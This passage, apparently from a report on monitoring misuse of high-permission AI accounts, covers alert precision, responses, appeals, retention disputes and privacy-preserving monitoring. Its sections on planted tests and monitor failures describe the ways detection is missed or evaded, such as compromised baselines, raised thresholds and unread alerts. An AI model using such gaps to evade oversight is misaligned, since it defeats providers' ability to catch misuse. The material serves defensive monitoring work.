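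Precision depends heavily on the assumed figure of 10 misused accounts. If good vetting left only one misused account in 10,000, the same detector's precision would be below 1%. A small programme can cope with low precision more easily than a large one. With 200 accounts, a 1% false positive rate produces two false alarms, and a reviewer can call both customers in a morning.

A false positive rate also needs a time period. If the detector checked every account daily with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent from day to day, it would flag 26% of honest accounts at least once in 30 days (1 − 0.99³⁰). In practice, the same few accounts tend to trigger it repeatedly, so the false alarms would be concentrated on fewer customers.

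### Adding a second signal

Suppose the provider acts only on accounts that also trigger a second signal, which flags 80% of misused accounts and 5% of legitimate ones. If the two signals are independent, 80% of the nine misused accounts remain (7.2), along with 5% of the 100 legitimate ones (5.0). That leaves about 12 accounts and raises precision to 59%, but the provider now misses about three of the 10 misused accounts instead of one.

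Two signals are independent here if honest accounts that trigger the first are no more likely than other honest accounts to trigger the second, and the same holds for misused accounts. Many pairs of signals are not independent. For example, a company VPN can make a login appear to come from a new country and also from an address listed as suspicious. Both alerts then have the same innocent cause, so the second adds little evidence. The last row of the table shows the result if half of the honest accounts that trigger the first signal also trigger the second.

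| Accounts | Misused | Legitimate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first signal | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Flagged by both, if independent | 7.2 | 5 | 59% |
| Flagged by both, if correlated | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |

A provider can check its own records for correlation between two signals by taking the first signal's alerts that reviewers have cleared and counting how many of those accounts also triggered the second. If 50 in 100 did, and the second signal normally flags 5 in 100 honest accounts, the signals are correlated. A login from an unknown device and a request about a system outside the approval make a better pair, although a new employee who hasn't read the test plan could cause both.

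Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of misused accounts that trigger it divided by the share of legitimate accounts that do. The provider multiplies the starting odds by each independent signal's ratio:

1/999 × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 1.44

Odds of 1.44 to 1 equal a probability of 59%, as before. If 60% of misused accounts and 50% of honest testers run long sessions, session length has a ratio of only 1.2 and is hardly worth including.

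Evidence of innocence has a likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose the provider suspects theft and asks for a new login with a hardware key, which 95% of honest users and 5% of thieves would complete. A completed login multiplies the odds of theft by 0.05/0.95, which reduces its probability from 59% to about 7%. It wouldn't change the probability that the user is a dishonest insider, because an insider has the key.

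### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to do to an honest customer:

P × harm prevented > (1 − P) × cost of a mistake

P is the probability that the alert is right. When P is 8%, suspending an account makes sense only if a correct suspension would prevent at least 11 times as much harm as a mistaken one would cause. At 59%, it would have to prevent only about 0.7 times as much. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the calculation shows why a weak alert can justify making a user log in again but not suspending their account.

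| Response | Evidence needed first | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | One unexplained departure from the baseline | A short reply |
| Require a new login | A sign that someone else is using the account | Usually seconds |
| Return the account to standard safeguards | Two independent signals, or no credible answer about work outside the approval | More refusals, while ordinary work continues |
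| Suspend the account | Strong evidence of serious misuse, or a credible sign of harm under way | All work with the model stops |
| Revoke the approval | A finished review, normally with the customer's reply | The customer has to reapply or find another provider |
| Report to the police or a victim | Evidence of a specific crime or threat, or a legal duty to report | Outsiders learn about confidential work |

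A provider doesn't have to take these steps in order. If someone is using an account to attack a hospital, the provider needs to suspend the account within minutes, even if nobody has asked the owner about the activity yet.

The third step is particularly useful for elevated-permission users. Daybreak's reduced refusals can be turned off separately, so a team can lose them and still use the model for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists "limiting access" as a penalty, which would cover this step, though it doesn't list the step separately. GPT-6 Cyber has no standard version, so the equivalent is to move the team to a general model. This step does little against a reseller whose customers only want cheap answers to ordinary questions.

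OpenAI uses a similar progression for suspicious biology and chemistry requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, it may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

OpenAI may also block a single user's safety identifier if it is highly confident that the person broke its rules. It can't currently unblock an identifier. If a blocked employee turns out to be innocent, the customer would presumably have to issue a new identifier, although OpenAI tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The customer should therefore keep a record of who cleared the employee and why.

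### Stolen keys and dishonest customers

A dishonest customer and a thief with a stolen key can send the same requests, but the provider should respond to them differently. In a theft, the customer is a victim, and any delay gives the thief more time with the model, so the provider should cancel the key or session first and investigate afterwards. If there was no theft, the customer has to install a new key but keeps its approval.

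OpenAI treats restrictions for suspected unauthorised access separately from safety suspensions, and advises affected users to change their password and replace any exposed API keys. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert* also recommends logging out of all devices and turning on a second login step. Customers should take all four steps, because changing the password may not disable a copied key or end an open session. The provider should contact them through a phone number or contact person recorded during set-up, because an intruder may be reading the account's email.

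The provider usually needs more evidence before it acts on suspected misuse by the customer. It needs to establish which request broke which term of the approval, and whether the customer has a credible explanation. If it suspects one employee, it should ask someone outside that employee's team. If it suspects the organisation itself, it should save the relevant records and look for linked accounts before asking, because a question could prompt the people involved to move to other accounts.

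Suppose someone sends requests with Aldermere Bank's key from an address that isn't on the bank's allowlist. The requests fail, but the key has probably leaked, and OpenAI can cancel it immediately. Cancelling it does little harm even if the bank had only changed its internet provider, because the bank's software was already failing and a new key adds a few minutes to the repair. The tester who resumed forbidden requests from a colleague's account on 19 January needs a different response. The bank can block both accounts in its own software while a manager speaks to the two employees, so the other four testers can keep working.

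Providers can confuse the two cases. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company wrote that it had used the API only for three small website demonstrations. It suspected that someone had stolen a key, but OpenAI rejected its appeal. OpenAI's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

Dishonest customers can also claim that someone stole their key. If the customer replaces the key and the same kind of request resumes from the customer's own office with the new one, theft is no longer a good explanation, unless the thief is inside the customer's network.

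### Who reviews an alert

Microsoft's 2025 description of monitoring for OpenAI models on Azure sets out two levels of review for flagged prompts and answers. A language model normally checks them first. If the model's confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read them on a secure workstation, with temporary permission from a team manager. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. Except in severe or recurring cases, customers typically get a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Some customers are exempt from human review, which Microsoft warns may make detection less accurate.

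Human review is most useful when the same request could be innocent or criminal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which concerns threats of violence, explains that human review is needed because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent. Once reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and may ban the person's other accounts.

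Reviewers of security work also need to understand it. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), relaying 404 Media's reporting, describes Codex users who received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been reverse engineering Samsung television software. Reports of bans began on 12 October, and two weeks later an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. A reviewer who knew that researchers routinely study devices this way might have cleared these users sooner.

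With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can decide whether to enforce its rules based on an alert's category and severity alone, and customers investigate using their own records. Anthropic found that many customers, especially in regulated industries, want their own staff to review flags. The reviewer shouldn't belong to the team under review, because an insider could then clear their own alert.

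### How users appeal

OpenAI's suspension and closure emails contain an appeal link, and owners of closed accounts can use a web form if they can't access the email. OpenAI asks appellants for their user and organisation IDs, an explanation of the activity, the dates of any suspected unauthorised access, and the steps they took to secure the account. A customer can answer much faster if it already records which employee or program holds each key.

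According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If a thief has changed the password, the user would need another way to reach the form.

A user can lose elevated permissions without losing their account. In August 2026, OpenAI offered no appeal against a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff couldn't override or explain the result. A security team could therefore keep its OpenAI account but have no formal way to challenge the loss of the access it needed.

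An appeal also needs evidence that someone can examine. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and online platforms in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of suspension cases, so the centre couldn't review those decisions independently. Those cases concern social media, but an AI provider with zero data retention faces the same difficulty unless the customer saved the requests and agrees to share them.

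Reversing a suspension can also be a mistake. In *Doe Declaration and Exhibits* (Doe, 2026), a woman alleges that a ChatGPT user kept harassing her after OpenAI restored his account. The person deciding an appeal should look for new evidence, such as a letter of authorisation, and a restored account should stay under closer review for a while.

### When the suspended team is handling an incident

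An honest security team looks suspicious when it responds to a break-in. Its members work through the night, send far more requests than usual and paste malicious code into prompts. They may also bring in outside specialists who log in from new places. False alarms are therefore most likely during a break-in, when suspending the team's access would do the most damage.

Suppose Aldermere finds malware on a payment server at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and asks the model what the malware does. If OpenAI suspended the account at 3 a.m., the team would have to analyse the code by hand while the intruder was still in the network. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page gives 10 business days as the target for completing reviews of reports, appeals and complaints, so an appeal could be decided two weeks after the bank needed the answer.

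Large mistakes happen even at companies that can fix them quickly. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI found that an error had suspended some users' accounts. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the status updates, shows that OpenAI identified the problem at 2:20 p.m. UTC and was still monitoring the restored accounts at 7:09 p.m. A five-hour outage is long for a team trying to stop an attack, even if it is short for most customers.

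Smaller cases can take longer because only one customer notices. In another forum post, *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a customer reported losing an organisation's account while using Codex to write commands for moving the organisation's own servers. The customer believed OpenAI's system had mistaken the commands for suspicious activity, and found no appeal form or link in the deactivation message.

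Providers can limit the damage from a false alarm by restricting only the service involved. In November 2026, Google wrongly suspended a developer's whole account, so he could also have lost his email and files. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported that Google attributed the suspension to its system for detecting hijacked accounts, and said that misuse of its AI tools alone would disable only those tools, after a warning. Google also promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message. For a restricted model, a hardware key would be a safer way to recover access, because criminals can take over phone numbers.

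Customers should arrange an emergency contact with the provider before they need one, and find out whether anyone answers at weekends. During an incident, they can tell that contact which employees are working and how long they expect the unusual activity to last. They should also have a second approved model ready, preferably from another company, because the first provider could be right to suspend an account that an intruder has taken over.

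### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It had reported between 690,000 and 1.45 million bans in each of the three previous half-years (reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026). The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which relays Anthropic's numbers.

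| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Users appealed 3.3–3.6% of bans in all three periods, so the rise in successful appeals didn't come from a greater tendency to appeal. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

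They also can't show how accurate Anthropic's detectors are. Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of its bans in early 2026, but a wrongful ban counts as correct if the user never appeals. Calculating the false positive rate would require the number of legitimate accounts Anthropic monitored, which it doesn't give.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate moderation data for the EU. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and four other services as covered, but not the API, and states that the data count warnings as suspensions. Readers therefore can't tell from these data how often OpenAI cuts off businesses that use its API.

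Figures from other online platforms suggest that many moderation decisions are reversed when users challenge them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in the EU in two years. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, calculated that platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the complaints with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. Most of those complaints went to TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Google, and many concerned individual posts, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often security teams are mistakenly suspended.

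Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's transparency page separates users with elevated permissions from other users. A customer deciding whether to depend on a trusted access programme should ask the provider how many approved accounts it suspended in the past year, how many it restored, and how long restoration took.

### Testing with planted cases

A provider can count the false alarms its reviewers clear, but not the misuse nobody noticed. Checking unflagged accounts at random is a slow way to find missed misuse. In the example with 10,000 accounts, the detector missed one misused account among 9,891 unflagged ones. A team that examined 300 of those accounts would have a 3% chance of including the misused one.

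Planted cases solve this because the provider knows about the misuse in advance. Authorised testers imitate a thief, a reseller or a dishonest insider on live systems, using harmless targets they control. For example, they might connect from another network with a copied key, or have ten people share an account approved for one. Someone outside the review team keeps the list of tests, so reviewers handle the resulting alerts like any others.

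The share of misuse cases caught should count only those that someone recognised as misuse. If the detector raises an alert but the reviewer closes it as harmless, the monitor as a whole has missed the case.

Time to detection runs from the first forbidden action to the alert, and the team should separately record when a person read the alert and when they acted. If an alert appears after four minutes but nobody reads it for nine hours, a thief has those nine hours to keep working. The calculation should also include missed cases. If a monitor catches four of ten cases in 20 minutes and never finds the other six, a "median detection time of 20 minutes" is misleading, because more than half the cases went undetected.

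The team should count false alarms per account, using ordinary traffic rather than planted cases. If 200 accounts produce 30 false alarms in a month, the average is 0.15 per account. But if one penetration-testing firm receives 18 of those alarms, it gets one on most working days and may stop responding to them.

Customers can run their own tests, but should get the provider's agreement first, because a planted attempt to get around safeguards could lead to a real suspension. On OpenAI's API, testers should use a safety identifier created for the test, since OpenAI might permanently block an employee's usual one. The provider also has to keep planted activity out of the account's baseline.

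### How many tests are enough

Suppose a monitor catches every one of 60 planted cases. If its true miss rate is m, and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is:

chance of no misses = (1 − m)⁶⁰

A monitor with a miss rate of 5% has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of passing all 60 tests, which is about once in every 22 attempts. The 95% confidence limit is the miss rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, which here is 4.9%. The provider can be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below about 5%, but the tests can't show that it is zero.

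If a monitor misses nothing in testing, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate as 3 divided by the number of tests. With 60 tests, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. To lower it to 1%, the provider needs about 300 tests without a miss. A single miss in 60 tests raises the limit to nearly 8%.

The limit applies only to the mix of cases tested. If the 60 cases consist of 12 each of dishonest applicants, insiders, stolen credentials, resale and runaway agents, the monitor could still miss up to 22% of any one kind. Sixty copies of the same scenario are even less informative, because a monitor that catches one will probably catch them all.

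Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and found that 15 already had a commercial technical basis, but he judged those 15 ready only against users of low to medium capability. A provider should therefore give some testers the detector's rules and several weeks to evade them, and report those testers' results separately.

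### How monitors fail

A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, because a broken detector and a month without misuse both produce no alerts. Most failures leave some trace in the provider's or customer's records.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads the alerts | Alerts stay unopened for days, and planted cases get no response |
| Reviewers clear alerts out of habit | They close nearly all alerts within seconds, including planted ones |
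| Alerts go to the wrong place | A test alert never reaches the person on duty |
| A data feed has stopped | The bill lists requests that are missing from the monitoring records |
| Someone raised the threshold to reduce the workload | Alerts drop on one date, and so does the share of planted cases caught |
| A temporary exception never ended | An account's set-up test is still exempt months later |
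| A faulty rule flags honest users | Suspensions jump after an update, and more appeals succeed |
| The baseline includes a thief's activity | The account matches its history but not its approved application |

Alert delivery is easy to misconfigure. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* explains that customers set up alerts for API projects separately from those for ChatGPT and Codex. A bank that configures only the API will miss alerts about staff who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that the initial message for API projects contains only an ID, and the customer's software has to fetch the details using a key with the right permission. A useful test therefore continues after the server receives the ID, until a person has read the details.

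Faulty rules can run for weeks because each suspended user sees only their own case. In July, Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that the bug may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat service. A provider that tracks successful appeals separately for each detection rule is more likely to notice such a bug early. An overall average can hide it if other rules produce many more bans.

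A compromised baseline is harder to find because it already includes the thief's activity as normal use. Besides checking the account against its application, the provider can ask the customer to replace all its keys and explain any change in use. If Aldermere's requests fell by half after it replaced its keys, and none of its testers or programs had stopped working, someone else had probably been using the old keys.

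## Where detailed logging conflicts with confidentiality

The records that best help a reviewer clear an alert may contain secrets belonging to the customer's clients, patients or research partners. The customer often has a legal or contractual duty to control who stores and reads those secrets.

### What a full log holds

| Setting | What the log may contain | Main duty | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
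| Security team | Unpatched flaws, working exploits, network diagrams | Contract with the system's owner, and any agreed date for publishing a flaw | People the owner has authorised |
| Law firm | Case strategy, draft arguments, clients' admissions | The lawyer's duty of confidentiality and the client's legal privilege | The legal team, and suppliers who help it under confidentiality terms |
| Hospital | Names, diagnoses, scans, test results | Health-privacy law | Staff who need it for their work, and contractors under a suitable agreement |
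| Company research | Formulas, trial results, unfiled inventions | Trade-secret law and contracts with partners | People the company authorises, under confidentiality terms |

For a security team, the main problem is that a log can expose a software flaw before it is fixed. Researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Suppose one of Aldermere Bank's testers finds a flaw in a supplier's software on 4 January and works on it with a model until 22 January. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, the last of those prompts stays in the log until 21 February, but the supplier has until 4 April to release a fix. Anyone who stole the log while it held those prompts could use the flaw.

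Contracts usually determine who may read about such a flaw. If the payment company's letter lets only Aldermere's staff see the test results, the bank must ask the company again before a provider's reviewer can see them, however careful that reviewer is.

Unpublished research raises a similar problem. A company can lose trade-secret protection if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It can normally give the information to a supplier under a confidentiality contract without losing that protection. Doing so doesn't count as publishing an invention either, so it shouldn't prevent the company from patenting it. Sharing secrets that belong to someone else is harder. For example, a drug maker may have signed an agreement with a university that lists every organisation allowed to hold the results, and an AI provider is unlikely to be on the list.

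### Privileged legal material

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers almost everything about a client's case. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which US states have adopted with variations, a lawyer generally needs the client's informed consent or implied authorisation to reveal this information, and must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to it. The rules don't ban outside suppliers, and many firms already store case files with cloud companies.

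In 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised lawyers to get informed consent before entering client information into AI tools that learn from what users type. Providers can remove that concern by not training on customers' data, but a law firm still has to find out who can read the log. Anthropic, for example, says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

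Legal privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality. It lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer, even when a court would otherwise demand them. A client who voluntarily shows the communications to an outsider can lose this protection, but normally keeps it if the outsider is a supplier helping the lawyer. This exception covers an AI provider while it answers the lawyer's question, but applies less clearly when one of the provider's employees reads the same prompt for the provider's own safety purposes. A cautious firm won't want to risk its client's privilege while that is uncertain.

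### Patient records under US law

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main source of US health-privacy rules, a hospital may give patient records to a contractor working on its behalf if the contractor signs a business associate agreement, which limits how it uses and discloses them. For most purposes other than treatment, both must also use or disclose only the minimum information necessary. A reviewer at an AI provider working under such an agreement may therefore read a patient's details if the agreement permits that use and the review requires it.

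HIPAA also requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient records, though they can do this without keeping the text of every prompt. Encryption doesn't remove the need for a business associate agreement, because the US health department treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key.

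A hospital can lawfully use models that come with 30-day retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists several ways to use the company's most capable models, called Covered Models, under such an agreement. These include a version of the API set up for HIPAA and chat on a similar Enterprise plan, both of which keep prompts for the standard 30 days.

An ordinary API account with standard retention can also reach Covered Models, but Anthropic's agreement doesn't cover that account. A developer who pasted a patient's record there would get a normal answer and no warning. A request to a Covered Model from an account with zero data retention (ZDR) at least returns an error, unless Anthropic has made an exception. A single API organisation can't combine HIPAA readiness with ZDR, so a hospital that needs both has to run two organisations and keep patient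 data out of the wrong one.

### What European law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, such as a patient's scan or a client's name, but usually not a flaw in a server. Its data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Its storage limitation principle forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Neither principle specifies how many days data may be kept.

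The regulation's preamble recognises processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network security as a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for using personal data. A provider can argue that it needs a month of records to detect a campaign that lasts a month. That argument weakens if another method detects the same campaign without giving staff a readable copy of the records, because the copy is then hard to call necessary. Health data need a further legal ground in addition to a legitimate interest.

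Under the GDPR, the company using an AI model is usually the controller, which decides why and how to process the data. The provider is usually a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. If a provider stores prompts for its own safety programme, it may become a controller for that purpose and need its own legal basis.

A processor also needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. This affects a software company that wants to send some of its clients' data to an AI model. Businesses told Anthropic that adding another company trusted with sensitive data meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts. A business with 400 clients might have to do this 400 times, even if the law permits the arrangement.

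### What can happen to a stored log

Someone may steal it. The amount at risk depends on how long the provider keeps each request:

requests held = requests per day × days kept

If Aldermere's six testers each make 80 requests by hand every working day, a 30-day log holds about 10,000 requests and a one-day log holds 480. The provider may hold similar logs for hundreds of other security teams, which makes its store a much more attractive target than any one customer's. ZDR removes the store, but an intruder inside the provider's live systems could still copy prompts as they arrive.

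Employees may also misuse a log. A single sentence in it might reveal an unpatched flaw in a bank's software, and a reviewer could sell the information. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could do this, and recording each access makes them easier to catch, but a dishonest reviewer could still use what they have read.

A court can order a provider to keep records it had promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the records as evidence. OpenAI had to keep saving new records until 26 September, and its usual 30-day deletion did not apply to the affected users during that time. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

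Those users had no part in the dispute. OpenAI told customers that the order affected API users without ZDR but not those with it, since their requests weren't logged and there was nothing to preserve. For a law firm or a security team, this is a strong argument against relying on a deletion date, because the provider may be unable to meet it even if it intends to.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) raised the possibility of government access to logs, noting that Anthropic's 30-day period matched one in a White House order on showing new models to the government before release. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order concerns models rather than customers' prompts. Ordinary warrants and subpoenas are a more realistic concern.

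A provider may find a new use for data it already collects. In August 2025, Anthropic gave users of its consumer plans until 28 September to opt out of having their chats used for training, according to Çıtak (2025, *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline*). The change excluded business customers, whose contracts offer more protection. The GDPR also restricts new uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. A customer negotiating a contract should have it limit the provider's use of the log to detecting misuse, and should ask what happens if the provider changes its policy.

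### OpenAI's warning in April 2026

OpenAI raised the conflict publicly on 14 April, when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an early security model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that access to such models might come with limits, especially for "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI was most concerned about customers who reached the models through another company's platform, where it might know less about the user, the environment or the purpose of a request.

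The warning followed from how OpenAI decided whom to trust. It wanted to give more people access to risky capabilities in return for stronger identity checks, clearer signs of intent and a better view of how they used the model. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI would lose much of that view at the same time as the model stopped refusing risky requests.

OpenAI wrote only that limits "may" apply, so it did not ban zero data retention (ZDR). But an honest applicant, such as a penetration-testing firm, could pass every identity check and still be unable to use the model if its clients' contracts forbade the records OpenAI might require.

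### Anthropic's 30-day requirement

Anthropic went further when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. It required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days for both models and for later ones of similar capability, wherever customers used them. Forrester pointed out that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements for that traffic and that customers couldn't opt out. The requirement also affected users without elevated permissions, because Fable was open to everyone.

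The change affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), since consumer plans and many business accounts already kept chats. An organisation could keep ZDR for older models and turn on retention only in the workspaces that needed the new ones. On Microsoft's cloud, this required a separate subscription. Records from customers who used the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud were stored within those companies' systems.

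Anthropic attached several safeguards to the stored data:

- By default, none of its staff can read the conversations.
- A person can read one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it.
- Only a small group of approved reviewers can do this, and a tamper-proof log records every access.
- Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

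Eligible organisations can also add their own encryption keys and receive records of who accessed their data. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and not to train new Claude models on it, according to Forrester. The safety uses included helping its safeguards block fewer harmless requests by mistake.

These limits make casual browsing by staff unlikely, but they protect users with elevated permissions less well than other customers, because a flag can both let a reviewer read a conversation and lead Anthropic to keep it longer. Approved security work triggers many flags. If Anthropic's systems flagged Aldermere's testers as often as Alfano and colleagues' detector might, about 27 times a day, they would flag more than 500 requests in a month of working days. Those would probably include the records the team most wants to protect, its exploits and descriptions of unpatched flaws.

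The 30 days are also a minimum. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Customers assessing the requirement therefore need to know how often Anthropic flags work like theirs, but Anthropic hasn't published that figure.

### The objections

Microsoft was reportedly among the first to react. On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the new terms. The lawyers were concerned about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft sells access to Claude through its cloud, so the reported restriction was unlikely to be a broader rejection of Anthropic's models.

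Banks, healthcare providers and law firms also objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that such firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR covers proprietary data only when they concern identifiable people, and it permits storage that has a legal basis and lasts for a justified period. US hospitals also had a lawful way to use the models.

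The customers' case is stronger when they cite specific duties. Many businesses must follow rules about who may see particular material, and Anthropic gave privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples. The businesses' own staff have the training and clearance to read this material, but a reviewer at Anthropic doesn't. The reviewer's access would therefore breach the rules, and keeping a tamper-proof record of it wouldn't prevent that.

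Few of these customers seem to have opposed monitoring itself. Anthropic reported that they generally understood the value of keeping data for security, and the endorsements it published mostly concern who controls the records. Wells Fargo, for example, wanted its logs kept in an environment it managed and encrypted with its own keys, while Anthropic ran the detection. Eight members of a group representing large US banks worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access, and when a person could look at it. Because Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, we can't tell from them how many customers remained dissatisfied.

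### Why Anthropic kept the requirement

Anthropic expected the complaints about retention, calling it "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" in an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. It saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same, but considered the records essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

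Anthropic's willingness to risk sales is some evidence that it believed this. But comparing requests over time only requires keeping a history somewhere. Anthropic's original rule also required the provider or its cloud partner to hold that history, and allowed approved staff to read parts of it.

OpenAI challenged that further step on 19 August. It agreed that some risks appear only over time, but said it was testing Private Safety Processing (PSP), which would alert its staff without showing them prompts or answers. This was a big change from its April warning, in which it treated ZDR as a use it couldn't see into.

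The next day, a source told Reuters that Anthropic would keep the 30-day period but let business customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic had been working on the plan for months, so it was probably not just a response to OpenAI. By then, both companies accepted that they needed a history of requests and were competing to limit how much of it their own staff had to see.

### The rule now in force

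On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its scheme for automatically monitoring records that customers can hold themselves. It also offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. The default remained 30 days' retention, although Willing's headline described the announcement as dropping the retention requirement.

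Anthropic extended both the requirement and the temporary arrangement to its newer models in November. The EFS rollout began on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Two days later, Pogorelec described it in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) as a public beta in which neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can review the content.

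At the start of December 2026, the position was as follows.

| Customer | Treatment of prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| Uses any Covered Model on default terms | Anthropic or its cloud partner keeps them for at least 30 days |
| Has temporary ZDR for Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Neither keeps them for the usual 30 days |
| Has joined EFS with its own storage | The customer keeps them in its own cloud account |
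| Uses only older Claude models | The customer's existing agreement applies |

Anthropic limits temporary zero data retention (ZDR) to customers it deems eligible, for their own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may also extend it to their business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw temporary ZDR, including in response to misuse.

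The arrangement also names only Fable models, so a security team using Mythos 5.2 can't assume that it qualifies, even though its prompts are likely to contain more dangerous material than an ordinary Fable user's. Unless the team has joined EFS or agreed other terms with Anthropic, it should expect the 30-day default.

Anthropic's help pages don't all describe the exception. Its page for healthcare customers still states that organisations with ZDR can't use Covered Models, apart from a note that Anthropic may authorise it for Claude Code. A hospital or law firm that believes it has temporary ZDR should get written confirmation that names the models, accounts and products covered. It should also decide which work to move to an older model if Anthropic withdraws the arrangement, since staff may have only a few days to switch.

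## How privacy-preserving monitoring works

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer systems that compare a customer's requests over time without showing the text to their own staff. These systems differ in how much history they keep, who stores it and who can decrypt it.

### Four requests about one server

Suppose someone uses an Aldermere Bank account to send a model four requests in 24 hours. They first ask how to find out which email software a supplier's server runs, although the supplier never agreed to a security test. They then ask how a published flaw in that software works, request a script that packs a folder into an encrypted archive, and finally ask how to send a large file without anyone noticing.

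A classifier scores these requests 3, 5, 2 and 4 out of 10, as in the earlier running-score example. No single request reaches the alert line of 7, but their total of 14 is above the daily line of 12, so only a monitor that adds up the scores will raise an alert.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What the monitor reads | What alert leaves | Who can investigate the text |
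|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with per-request screening | Nobody at OpenAI, after the reply | Nobody, as no text remains | One request at a time | A result for that request | The customer, if it keeps its own logs |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI, but only for features that save data | OpenAI by default | One request at a time | A result for that request | The customer |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | OpenAI and the customer, if the customer turns on its own keys | Related requests | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | The customer |
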